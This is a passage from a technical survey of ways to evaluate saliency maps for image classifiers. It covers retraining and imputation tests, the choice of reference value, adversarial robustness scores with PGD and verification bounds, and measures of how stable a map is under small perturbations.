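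ROAR requires a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets for 18 ways of ranking pixels and trained five networks on each. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, because of the computation.

A deeper objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than they reflect one particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. The original model may have used the removed pixels even if accuracy does not drop, because the new network can learn to use redundant ones instead.

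An experiment by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data shows the ambiguity. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking, although this ranking was the worst possible. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model may well have relied on them. If it did, the test without retraining correctly reflected which features the model used, while ROAR correctly reflected which features carried information about the label.

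*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A correct map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a gap where the object was, and the retrained network can infer the side from the gap. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map scores poorly.

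### Filling gaps from the neighbouring pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images, which were black-and-white patterns without any of the photographs' pixel values. With masks from one SmoothGrad variant, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

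Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third subtracts whatever part of that shape information the filled image does not reveal. If every gap is the same flat grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the class information in the mask's shape. A good filling method should therefore make the gaps hard to find.

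The resulting test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps by noisy linear imputation and skips the retraining:

1. Remove a chosen share of the pixels in the map's order.
2. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets its value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, which add up to 1.
3. Solve all the equations together, since many of the neighbours are missing as well.
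4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels as exact averages.
5. Run the original classifier on the filled images and record its accuracy. Repeat for other shares, and with the least important pixels removed first.

If a single missing pixel has four direct neighbours of 0.6 and four diagonal neighbours of 0.3, its new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5, plus the noise.

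Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the most important pixels first, as deletion does, and again by removing the least important first, which produces the images of an insertion curve in reverse order. Without retraining, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels and 0.58 with linear filling. Retraining also changed the rankings much less under linear filling. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 for the fixed colour and 0.84 for linear filling. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

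The improved agreement does not prove that the rankings are right. Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. The proof above also still applies to linear filling. A removed pixel inside an evenly black dog is filled with nearly the same black from its neighbours, so the dog's interior stays visible until the surrounding pixels are removed too.

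This may give smooth maps an advantage, because removing the pixels they rank highest takes out whole patches and leaves fewer neighbours from which to recover the missing values. ROAR had shown a similar pattern in 2021, when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* smoothed its own maps and their result rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), revised for a workshop in 2026, reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

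### When the choice changes a ranking

Changing the reference value can reverse the best deletion ranking, even for a linear classifier. If the class score is the sum of w_i × x_i plus a constant, replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the score by w_i × (x_i − r). The best deletion ranking puts the pixels with the largest drops first. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.5, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. With a black reference (r = 0), the drops are 1.5 and 0.9, so the first pixel should rank higher. With a grey reference (r = 0.4), the drops are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second pixel should rank higher.

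For this classifier, integrated gradients with reference r gives each pixel w_i × (x_i − r), so it is optimal when the test uses the same reference as the map, but may not be otherwise. *Back to the Baseline* proves that occlusion and RISE are also optimal for linear models when the reference is zero. It also concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for deletion when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels. Such noise changes the score by w_i/2 on average, so the best order does depend only on the weights. However, the order in the proof is reversed, because adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the class score. The lowest deletion score comes from starting with the smallest weights.

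In 2020 Hsieh and colleagues tested the effect of matching references on neural networks. They computed every map that needed a reference with a value of 0, then ran insertion and deletion with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and uniform noise. These are the insertion scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in white on black. The areas are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so only comparisons within a column are informative:

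| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 803 | 424 | 318 | 205 | 207 | 177 |
| SHAP | 657 | 413 | 137 | 79 | 90 | 126 |
| Plain gradient | 393 | 294 | 218 | 221 | 235 | 174 |
| Expected gradients | 450 | 341 | 382 | 286 | 276 | 229 |
| Random ranking | 121 | 79 | 49 | 67 | 81 | 52 |

Integrated gradients scored twice as high as the plain gradient with a reference value of 0, but lower than it at 0.75 and 1. SHAP fell from well above the plain gradient to barely above a random ranking. On deletion, SHAP was the best of nine methods at 0 and worse than random at 0.75 and 1. A counterfactual method, which looks for a small change that alters the prediction, rose from last at 0 to first at 0.5 and above. Expected gradients, which averages over many references instead of using one, varied less.

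The effect was much weaker on ImageNet. SHAP stayed among the three best methods on deletion with every reference, although it beat a random ranking on insertion only when the reference was 0. Integrated gradients ranked first on insertion with references of 0 and 0.25 and between second and fifth elsewhere. MNIST is probably an extreme case, because a black reference is identical to the background of every digit.

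*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compares rankings of nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using black, white and two kinds of random replacement. It measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For a deletion score that removes individual pixels, tau was sometimes below 0.2, so two replacements put only about 60% of pairs in the same order. For a deletion score that removes square patches, tau was always above 0.85. Removing patches may therefore make the choice of replacement less critical, but a consistent score can still be wrong, since both the pixel and patch scores ranked a random map well with a ResNet-50.

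The larger comparison in *Back to the Baseline* covers 11 references and 14,000 explanations. Deletion rankings for a ResNet-50 changed greatly with the reference. Insertion rankings were much steadier, but the paper attributes this to the strange images at the start of the curve, which favor the same methods whatever the reference. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score produced a ranking that was as unstable as the separate ones across ten references and 12 methods. An earlier study had found the combined score stable, but *Back to the Baseline* suggests that study left out the references that remove the most information.

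A smaller check in 2026 gave a more reassuring result. Møller and colleagues computed the combined score for three methods on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. One of the three was their own method, Ra-NEM. The last column comes from their main experiment on the same network, which used zero for deletion and blur for insertion:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Zero for deletion, blur for insertion |
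|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |

When deletion and insertion use the same reference, changing it alters the scores but not the order of the methods. Ra-NEM's score falls by almost half when blur replaces zero, probably because the blurred photograph still contains much of the evidence, but Ra-NEM still ranks first. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking appears stable. However, integrated gradients overtakes RISE in the last column, where deletion uses zero and insertion uses blur. If both experiments used the same images and settings, the opposite pairing would give 0.212 for RISE and only 0.019 for integrated gradients, so the order of these two methods would depend on how the evaluator pairs the references.

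A change of reference is most likely to alter the scale of the scores but not the ranking of methods when one method leads by a wide margin and no method shares its reference with the test. Rankings are less secure when the gaps are small, when a map and the test use the same reference, when important parts of the image are close to the reference in colour, or when insertion and deletion use different references. Researchers can check for this with little computation, because the maps stay the same and only the curves need recomputing. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several references for this reason. *MambaLIFT* chose mean colour as its main replacement before running the evaluation, so the results could not influence the choice, and then repeated the test with blur. With both replacements, its method outperformed integrated gradients with a matched noise reference.

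## Computing robustness scores for the marked pixels

Hsieh and colleagues proposed robustness scores in 2020 as a way to test a saliency map without removing any pixels, so the scores need no reference value. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It can brighten black pixels as well as darken white ones, so it can detect the importance of a black dog that a deletion test with a black reference misses. The changes are also small, so the altered image stays closer to a real photograph than an image with a third of its pixels blacked out.

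### The definition and its two assumptions

Let x be the image, δ the change to each pixel and S the set of pixels that the attack may change. The smallest successful change has the size

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that class(x + δ) ≠ class(x) and δ_i = 0 for every pixel i outside S

where class(x) is the predicted class. If a map marks the set Sr as relevant and S̄r contains all the other pixels, then Robustness-Sr = ε(Sr) and Robustness-S̄r = ε(S̄r).

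Hsieh and colleagues assume that even a small perturbation to the important pixels alone can easily change the prediction, so a good map should have a low Robustness-Sr. They also assume that perturbing only the other pixels affects the prediction less, so a good map should have a high Robustness-S̄r. Robustness-Sr therefore tests whether the marked pixels are necessary, and Robustness-S̄r tests whether they are sufficient.

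For a linear classifier, both scores have an exact formula. Suppose that a classifier of three pixels predicts "bird" as long as g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃ + b is above zero, and that g is 13 for the image in question. This distance from the threshold is the margin. If pixel values can take any size, the attack has to find changes that lower g by 13. Under the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), the cheapest way is to change each permitted pixel in proportion to its weight, which gives

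ε(S) = margin / ‖w_S‖

where ‖w_S‖ is the Euclidean norm of the weights in S. For pixel 3 alone, the minimum is 13/12. For pixels 1 and 2 together, ‖w_S‖ is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the minimum is 13/5 = 2.6, which the attack achieves by lowering x₁ by 1.56 and x₂ by 2.08. Three maps that each mark one pixel get these scores:

| Marked pixel | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | Robustness-S̄r (higher is better) |
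|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13/12 = 1.08 | 13/5 = 2.60 |
| 2 | 13/4 = 3.25 | 13/√153 = 1.05 |
| 1 | 13/3 = 4.33 | 13/√160 = 1.03 |

The two scores agree here, as they always do for a linear classifier under the Euclidean norm. The squared weights of the marked and unmarked pixels add up to a fixed total, so if one set of marked pixels is easier to attack than another, the pixels it leaves unmarked are harder to attack.

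Robustness-Sr and Robustness-S̄r can disagree about a map when pixels interact. Suppose two pixels have a value of 1, the map marks only pixel 1, and the classifier keeps its prediction as long as either pixel stays above 0.5. Changing just one of the pixels can't alter the prediction, so both scores are infinite, which is the worst possible result for Robustness-Sr and the best possible for Robustness-S̄r. If the classifier instead needs both pixels above 0.5, lowering either one by 0.5 is enough, so both scores are 0.5, which is good for Robustness-Sr and bad for Robustness-S̄r. An infinite score would make the average over many images infinite, so an evaluator has to choose a maximum perturbation size to record when a search fails, and report that maximum.

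### A curve over different numbers of marked pixels

A saliency map ranks the pixels but gives no cut-off between relevant and irrelevant ones. Hsieh and colleagues therefore mark the top 5% of pixels, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. They compute both scores at each of these nine sizes, average them over 100 images and plot the averages against the share of pixels marked. They compute the area under each curve in the same way as for insertion and deletion. The area depends on the units of both axes. With the share in percentage points, each curve spans 40 units, so dividing the area by 40 gives the curve's average height.

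In the linear example, marking the pixels in the order 3, 2, 1 gives Robustness-Sr values of 1.08, 1.03 and 1, with an area under the curve of 2.07. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 4.33, 2.6 and 1, with an area of 5.27. Both curves end at 1 because every pixel is then marked, so the score no longer depends on the map. Robustness-S̄r is undefined at that point because no pixels remain for the attack to change.

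A true Robustness-Sr curve can never rise. Every perturbation allowed with 5% of the pixels marked is still allowed with 10% marked, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. By the same argument, a true Robustness-S̄r curve can never fall.

Hsieh and colleagues relate the scores to deletion and insertion by treating removal as a kind of perturbation. They argue that if the worst change to the unmarked pixels does not alter the prediction, replacing those pixels with a reference value should not alter it either. This is guaranteed only when the replacement is a smaller change than the map's Robustness-S̄r. Replacing most of a photograph with black is usually a far larger change than the smallest adversarial one, so a good robustness score does not guarantee a good insertion score. Hsieh and colleagues describe the connection as rough.

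### Searching for the smallest perturbation

To compute ε(S), Hsieh and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from 2017, together with a binary search over the size of the perturbation:

1. Let S be the marked pixels for Robustness-Sr, or all the others for Robustness-S̄r.
2. Choose a trial size and start with a change of zero.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, and move the pixels one step in the direction that makes the predicted class less likely.
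4. Reset the change to zero at every pixel outside S. If the remaining change is larger than the trial size, scale it down to that size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 100 times. The attack succeeds if the prediction changes.
6. Try a smaller size after a success and a larger one after a failure, halving the interval each time. The score is the smallest size that succeeded.

For pixels 1 and 2 in the linear example, a search between 0 and 4 would find that the attack fails at 2, succeeds at 3, fails at 2.5, and succeeds at 2.75 and 2.625. These five attacks place the score between 2.5 and 2.625, and its exact value is 2.6.

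The 100 steps are the gradient steps within one attack, not steps of the binary search. With ten halvings at each of the nine sizes, one curve for one image would take up to 9,000 gradient steps. A deletion curve with 100 deletion steps takes 101 runs of the classifier and no gradients. For classifiers without useful gradients, such as decision trees, Hsieh and colleagues suggest computing the scores with attacks that need only the predicted class.

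PGD needs the binary search because it is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for the strongest error within a given perturbation size. *AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes such attacks from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes any error. Finding the smallest perturbation is harder, since the attack has to cause an error and shrink the perturbation at the same time. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, convert an improved version of PGD into a minimum-norm attack. It reduces the permitted size after a successful step and increases it after an unsuccessful one, so a single run replaces the repeated attacks. They apply it to whole images, but resetting the pixels outside S at each step would adapt it to robustness scores.

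### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from verification

An attack gives only an upper bound on each robustness score. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that a failed attack does not rule out a successful perturbation of that size.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A verifier computes a range for each class score that contains every value the score can take under perturbations up to a given size. If the bottom of the predicted class's range is above the top of every other class's range, no perturbation up to that size can change the prediction. The true minimum lies between the largest size the verifier can rule out and the smallest size at which an attack succeeds.

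The ranges are usually wider than necessary, which makes the lower bound loose. In the linear example, a crude verifier could let each permitted pixel change by up to ε independently of the others. With pixels 1 and 2, g could then fall by 7ε, so the verifier can guarantee the prediction only up to ε = 13/7 ≈ 1.86, although the true minimum is 2.6. For pixel 3 alone the guarantee is exact, so verification would understate the score of pixels 1 and 2 but not that of pixel 3. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

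For the MNIST digits, Fel and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how far a perturbation could raise another class's score above the predicted class's. The average limit was 4.58 with the simplest verification method and 1.55 with a combination of three methods. The true value was the same for both, so the simplest method overstated it by at least 3.03 on average. For ImageNet, they sampled perturbations to estimate the range of values in a late layer and verified only the rest of the network, so the resulting limits were not guaranteed. Hsieh and colleagues had rejected verification for their own scores because it was too slow and its bounds were often much looser than those from attacks.

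Scale is still the main obstacle. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that optimal explanations of this kind are hard to compute except for small networks with tens of non-linear units or few inputs. Its method sorts features into three groups: those where the verifier proves that the prediction holds, those where it finds a change that alters the prediction, and those where it reaches no conclusion.

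Researchers in formal verification have arrived at nearly the same idea as Robustness-S̄r. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for a set of features that provably keeps the prediction unchanged however the other features vary within a given range. *FAME* (2026) uses the same kind of definition and notes that the set of all features always satisfies it, so the useful explanations are the smallest ones. A set is sufficient at size ε if its Robustness-S̄r is above ε. These methods fix ε and shrink the set by dropping each feature that the verifier finds unnecessary, whereas Robustness-S̄r is measured for a fixed set.

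The result depends on the chosen size ε. In the linear example with ε = 2, pixel 3 is sufficient by itself, because an attack on pixels 1 and 2 needs a size of 2.6. With ε = 3, pixel 3 is no longer sufficient, and the explanation must also include pixel 1 or pixel 2. Either one is enough, so the explanation also depends on which of them the method tries to drop first.

### How a weak attack distorts the scores

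An attack can only overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so a weak attack makes a map look worse on Robustness-Sr and better on Robustness-S̄r. It can also change the ranking of the maps, because it can fail on one set of pixels and work well on another. The ranking would stay the same if every estimate were too high by the same factor.

A small change to the linear example can cause this. Suppose g does not respond to pixel 3 until that pixel has changed by 0.1. The true minimum for pixel 3 rises only from 1.08 to 1.18, so pixel 3 is still the best one to mark. But its gradient is zero at the original image, so PGD never moves it and fails at every trial size. The best map then gets the worst possible Robustness-Sr. A map that marks pixel 1 gets an undeservedly good Robustness-S̄r, because PGD now changes only pixel 2 and reports 3.25 instead of about 1.1. Starting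 the attack from several random points could fix this, since some would lie beyond the flat section.

Scionis and colleagues tested how far attacks on whole images fall short of finding the smallest successful perturbation, using 30 classifiers trained to resist perturbations. For each image they took the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a large pool, then calculated an index on which 100% means that an attack does as well as the whole pool. Under the Euclidean norm, AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, scored 99.99% on one classifier and 93.67% on another. Their own combination of attacks scored 99.95% and 98.42%. They had to estimate AutoAttack's score from ten perturbation sizes, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, because the shortfall varies between classifiers, an evaluator cannot correct for a weak attack with a constant factor.

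The same approach would improve robustness scores. The evaluator would run several different attacks on each set of pixels and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. The evaluator can also check whether the measured Robustness-Sr rises when more pixels are marked. If it does, the attack must have missed a perturbation, and the evaluator can reuse the smaller one found for the previous set.

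A map may also score better if it was made with the same attack that is used to score it. Fel and colleagues give this as a reason for the good Robustness-Sr of Greedy-AS, a method that uses PGD to choose its pixels. Scoring the maps with an attack that wasn't used to make them would show how much of the advantage remains.

### The choice of norm

Hsieh and colleagues use the Euclidean (L2) norm. The main alternatives are L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L∞ (the largest change to any single pixel), and L0 (the number of pixels changed). Scionis and colleagues warn that a classifier may resist dense perturbations, which spread over the whole image, but be much weaker against sparse ones.

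The norm can also change which map scores better. For a linear classifier, the smallest L1 perturbation puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest weight, so its size is the margin divided by that weight. The smallest L∞ perturbation changes every permitted pixel by the same amount, so its size is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Take a margin of 24 and two maps, one marking two pixels with weights of 6 and 6 and the other marking two with weights of 8 and 1:

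| Norm | Weights 6 and 6 | Weights 8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| L∞ | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The map that marks 8 and 1 has the better Robustness-Sr under L1 but the worse one under L2 and L∞. A map tends to score better under L1 if it includes one very sensitive pixel, and better under L∞ if it includes many moderately sensitive ones.

The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Hsieh and colleagues load their ImageNet photographs with values from 0 to 1, subtract the mean colour and divide by about 0.225. The division makes a perturbation about 4.4 times as large. Sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only if both the norm and the scale match.

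### Blank areas and target classes

Marking blank areas can improve a saliency map's robustness score. Hsieh and colleagues show a handwritten "2" in white on black. Darkening one part of the stroke makes it resemble a "7", and whitening parts of the empty background makes it resemble a "0", an "8" or a "9". These background areas are pertinent negatives, meaning that the prediction depends on their being empty. Deletion with a black reference cannot detect them because they are already black, but a map that marks them can get a low Robustness-Sr because the attack can fill them in.

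The robustness scores measure how changes to pixels would alter the prediction, not how much each pixel contributes to the current class score. If pixel 3 in the linear example has a value of 0, it contributes 12 × 0 = 0 to g, but its Robustness-Sr is still 1.08 because the formula uses only the weights and the margin. Integrated gradients with a black reference would give this pixel no importance, while the robustness scores rank it first. A pixel may also be easy to attack because of a quirk of the network unrelated to the object. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is designed to find the regions most vulnerable to attack, and they rely on example images to argue that such regions can still be meaningful.

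Under the ordinary definition, δ may change the prediction to any other class. A targeted version replaces the condition class(x + δ) ≠ class(x) with class(x + δ) = t, where t is a class that the evaluator chooses. It helps explain why the classifier predicted one class and not another. For a handwritten "7", the explanation for why the prediction is not "9" marks the upper left, where extra strokes would close the loop of a "9". The explanation for why it is not "2" marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the "7" into a "2". The ordinary minimum is the smallest of the targeted minimums over all the other classes.

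Fel and colleagues run the analysis for their targeted explanations twice, once with perturbations that only raise pixel values and once with perturbations that only lower them. The resulting map shows where ink has to be added and where it has to be removed, for instance to turn a "4" into a "9".

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) answers the targeted question with a guarantee. It ranks the features by sensitivity and fixes the size of the perturbation. A binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features can change together while a verifier proves that the prediction cannot become the target class. If changing the most sensitive feature alone could produce the target class, the explanation is empty, and a smaller perturbation may be needed to get a useful one.

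### Undoing a fixed perturbation in the map's order

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, combine an adversarial perturbation with an insertion curve. They perturb the image with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. They set this amount to 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. They then restore the original pixels in the map's order, most important first, and record the probability of the class. A larger area under the curve indicates a better map. They do not search for a minimum perturbation size, as Hsieh and colleagues do, so each curve needs only one attack.

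They point out that deletion to black is an extreme case of the same attack. If the gradient is negative at every pixel and the step is 255/255 instead of 1/255, the attack turns the whole image black. With the small step, the perturbed image hardly differs from the original, and the curves are much smoother. The probability rose or stayed level at 97% of the steps, compared with 65% to 67% for insertion. Deletion curves fell or stayed level at 65% of the steps.

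Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods and two control maps on three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays) with five network architectures each. One control map consists of random values and should come last. The other is the output of the Canny edge detector, which ignores the classifier and should come second to last. They also computed Kendall's tau between the rankings from all 15 combinations of dataset and architecture:

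| Score | Edge map second to last (of 15) | Random map last (of 15) | Average tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 | 0.236 |
| Insertion from black | 4 | 11 | 0.353 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 | 12 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 | 15 | 0.466 |

The control maps provide stronger evidence than the consistency of the rankings. On average, deletion gave the random map a slightly better score than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The advantage in consistency over insertion from blur is small, given that tau varied between pairs of rankings with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.31. Consistency is also an uncertain sign of quality, because an attribution method may really be more faithful for one network than for another.

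The test is biased toward gradient maps. When a perturbation is as small as 1/255, a network behaves almost like a linear function. Restoring a pixel then recovers an amount of probability proportional to the absolute value of its gradient, so the best possible order is close to that of the plain gradient map. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were the top two on all three datasets. This near-linearity also explains much of the smoothness, since restoring a pixel in a linear function can never undo the recovery. Nieradzik and colleagues found the same ranking when they repeated the experiments with PGD, but PGD also uses gradients, so this does not test for the bias.

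Their SmoothGrad tuning example fits the same explanation. Among four noise levels, their score selected the lowest, which is closest to the plain gradient, while deletion selected the highest. They considered their score's choice correct because that map looked best, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

Nieradzik and colleagues recommend against L2 perturbations, which can change pixel values by fractions that an image file cannot store. They also skip images on which the attack fails. FGSM succeeded on 95.8% of the chest X-rays and PGD on all of them, so skipping had little effect there. With a classifier that resists small perturbations, skipping could leave only the images that are easiest to attack. They acknowledge that the method is also limited when the classifier assigns a class because some object is absent, since there is then no particular region of the image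 to mark or attack.

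## Measuring how much a map changes when the image barely changes

While Robustness-Sr measures the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, stability measures apply small perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged and record how much the map changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a clinician who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a visually identical scan gets the same diagnosis but its map highlights a different place, the clinician has no reason to trust either map.

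### Maximum and average sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map that any small change to the image can cause. If Φ(x) is the map for image x and r is the permitted size of the change, then

SENS_max(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, add an average version:

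SENS_avg(x) = ∫ D(Φ(x), Φ(z)) p(z) dz

Here D is a distance between maps and p(z) is the weight given to each neighbour z. The neighbours must lie within r of the image and have the same predicted class. Lower values on both measures mean a more stable map.

Suppose an image has one pixel with the value 0.05, the class score is max(0, x), and the map is the plain gradient. The gradient is 1 above zero and 0 below it. With r = 0.1, the neighbours run from −0.05 to 0.15, and a quarter of them are below zero, so the maximum sensitivity is 1 and the average is 0.25 if all neighbours count equally.

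An older alternative is the change in the map divided by the change in the image. In this example the nearest neighbour with a different gradient is 0.05 away, so the ratio is about 20, and it grows without limit as the pixel's value approaches zero. Many networks contain units that compute exactly this function. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity because it stays finite whenever the map's values are bounded. They estimate it by trying random neighbours, so the estimate never exceeds the true maximum but may fall below it.

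Both measures depend on the map's scale. Multiplying every value by 10 multiplies the sensitivity by 10 but leaves the insertion and deletion scores unchanged. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only if their maps are on a common scale. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its values.

### Top-k overlap and rank correlation

Ghorbani and colleagues also used two measures that depend only on the order of the pixels. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important pixels that the maps of an image x and its perturbed copy x′ have in common:

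Overlap = |S_k(x) ∩ S_k(x′)| / k

where S_k(x) is the set of the k highest-ranked pixels. Two unrelated maps of n pixels overlap by k/n on average, which is 2% for the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Their other measure is the Spearman correlation between the two maps, which covers all the pixels, including the many unimportant ones.

A 2017 study tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. DeepLIFT passes importance back through the network by comparing its activations with those for a reference image. When every pixel was randomly raised or lowered by 8 levels out of 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000.

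Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. One attack repeatedly adjusts the image to reduce the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, then keeps the version that changes the map most without changing the prediction. Another shifts importance to a region the attacker chooses. For a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the classifier still predicted "trailer truck".

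A gradient map describes how the network responds at one image. If the network responds differently to the original and the perturbed copy, their maps can differ and both be correct. An unstable map may therefore accurately describe a classifier that is itself unstable, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken.

Hsieh and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2020 for the poor stability of Greedy-AS, their method for finding the pixels that are easiest to attack. They measured sensitivity as 1 minus the smallest overlap near the image. Their printed formula subtracts the largest overlap, which would always give 0 because the neighbourhood includes the image itself. For the top 20% of pixels in MNIST digits, Greedy-AS had a sensitivity of 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the plain gradient, 0.20 for expected gradients and 0.85 for a random ranking.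 They suspect the high value comes largely from the classifier, whose decision boundary Greedy-AS is meant to follow.

### Perfect stability from a constant map

If a saliency method marks the same blob in the centre of every image, its maximum and average sensitivity are 0, and its top-k overlap and Spearman correlation are 1, for every image and every perturbation. Replacing all the classifier's weights with random numbers would not change these values, so they carry no information about the classifier. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant map scores best on their measure.

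Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used a centred blob of this kind as a control in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a study of a detector for AI-generated photographs. When they removed the pixels each map marked in the generated photographs, the blob did worse than a random map.

### Why smoothing makes a map more stable

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. In the one-pixel example, suppose the noise is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. The smoothed gradient is the share of noisy copies above zero, which is 0.625 at the original value of 0.05. It falls to 0.375 at −0.05 and rises to 0.875 at 0.15. The maximum sensitivity drops from 1 to 0.25 and the average from 0.25 to 0.125, because smoothing replaces the gradient's jump at zero with a gradual slope.

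Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The smoothed map's maximum sensitivity is at most the average of the original map's maximum sensitivity over the noisy copies. A change to the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the averaged map is the average of the changes in the copies' maps. Averaging dilutes large changes that occur in only a few copies, and changes in opposite directions cancel.

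Extreme smoothing would make a map nearly constant, but moderate smoothing doesn't necessarily make it less faithful. In 2019 Yeh and colleagues also measured infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in class score that a map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. For gradient maps on ImageNet, SmoothGrad cut maximum sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 and infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, maximum sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

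### Shifts of one or two pixels

If a map's ten highest pixels form a vertical line and a perturbation shifts that line one pixel to the right, the top-10 overlap is 0, the same as if the line had moved to the far corner of the image. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argued that this insensitivity to distance makes random noise look as strong as a deliberate attack on the map.

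Their locality-sensitive measures count a pixel as matched if it lies close to a top pixel of the other map. Let S be the top k pixels for the original image, T the top k for the perturbed copy, and N_w(T) all the pixels within w rows and w columns of a pixel in T. Then

Precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k and Recall = |N_w(S) ∩ T| / k

With w = 0, both equal the ordinary overlap. With w = 1, both are 1 for the shifted line. For one photograph of a flower, an attack on integrated gradients reduced the top-1,000 overlap to 0.14, but precision was 0.37 with w = 1 and 0.62 with w = 2. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the average overlap after the attack was near 40%, while precision with w = 1 was above 90%, because the attack had mostly moved the top pixels by a single position.

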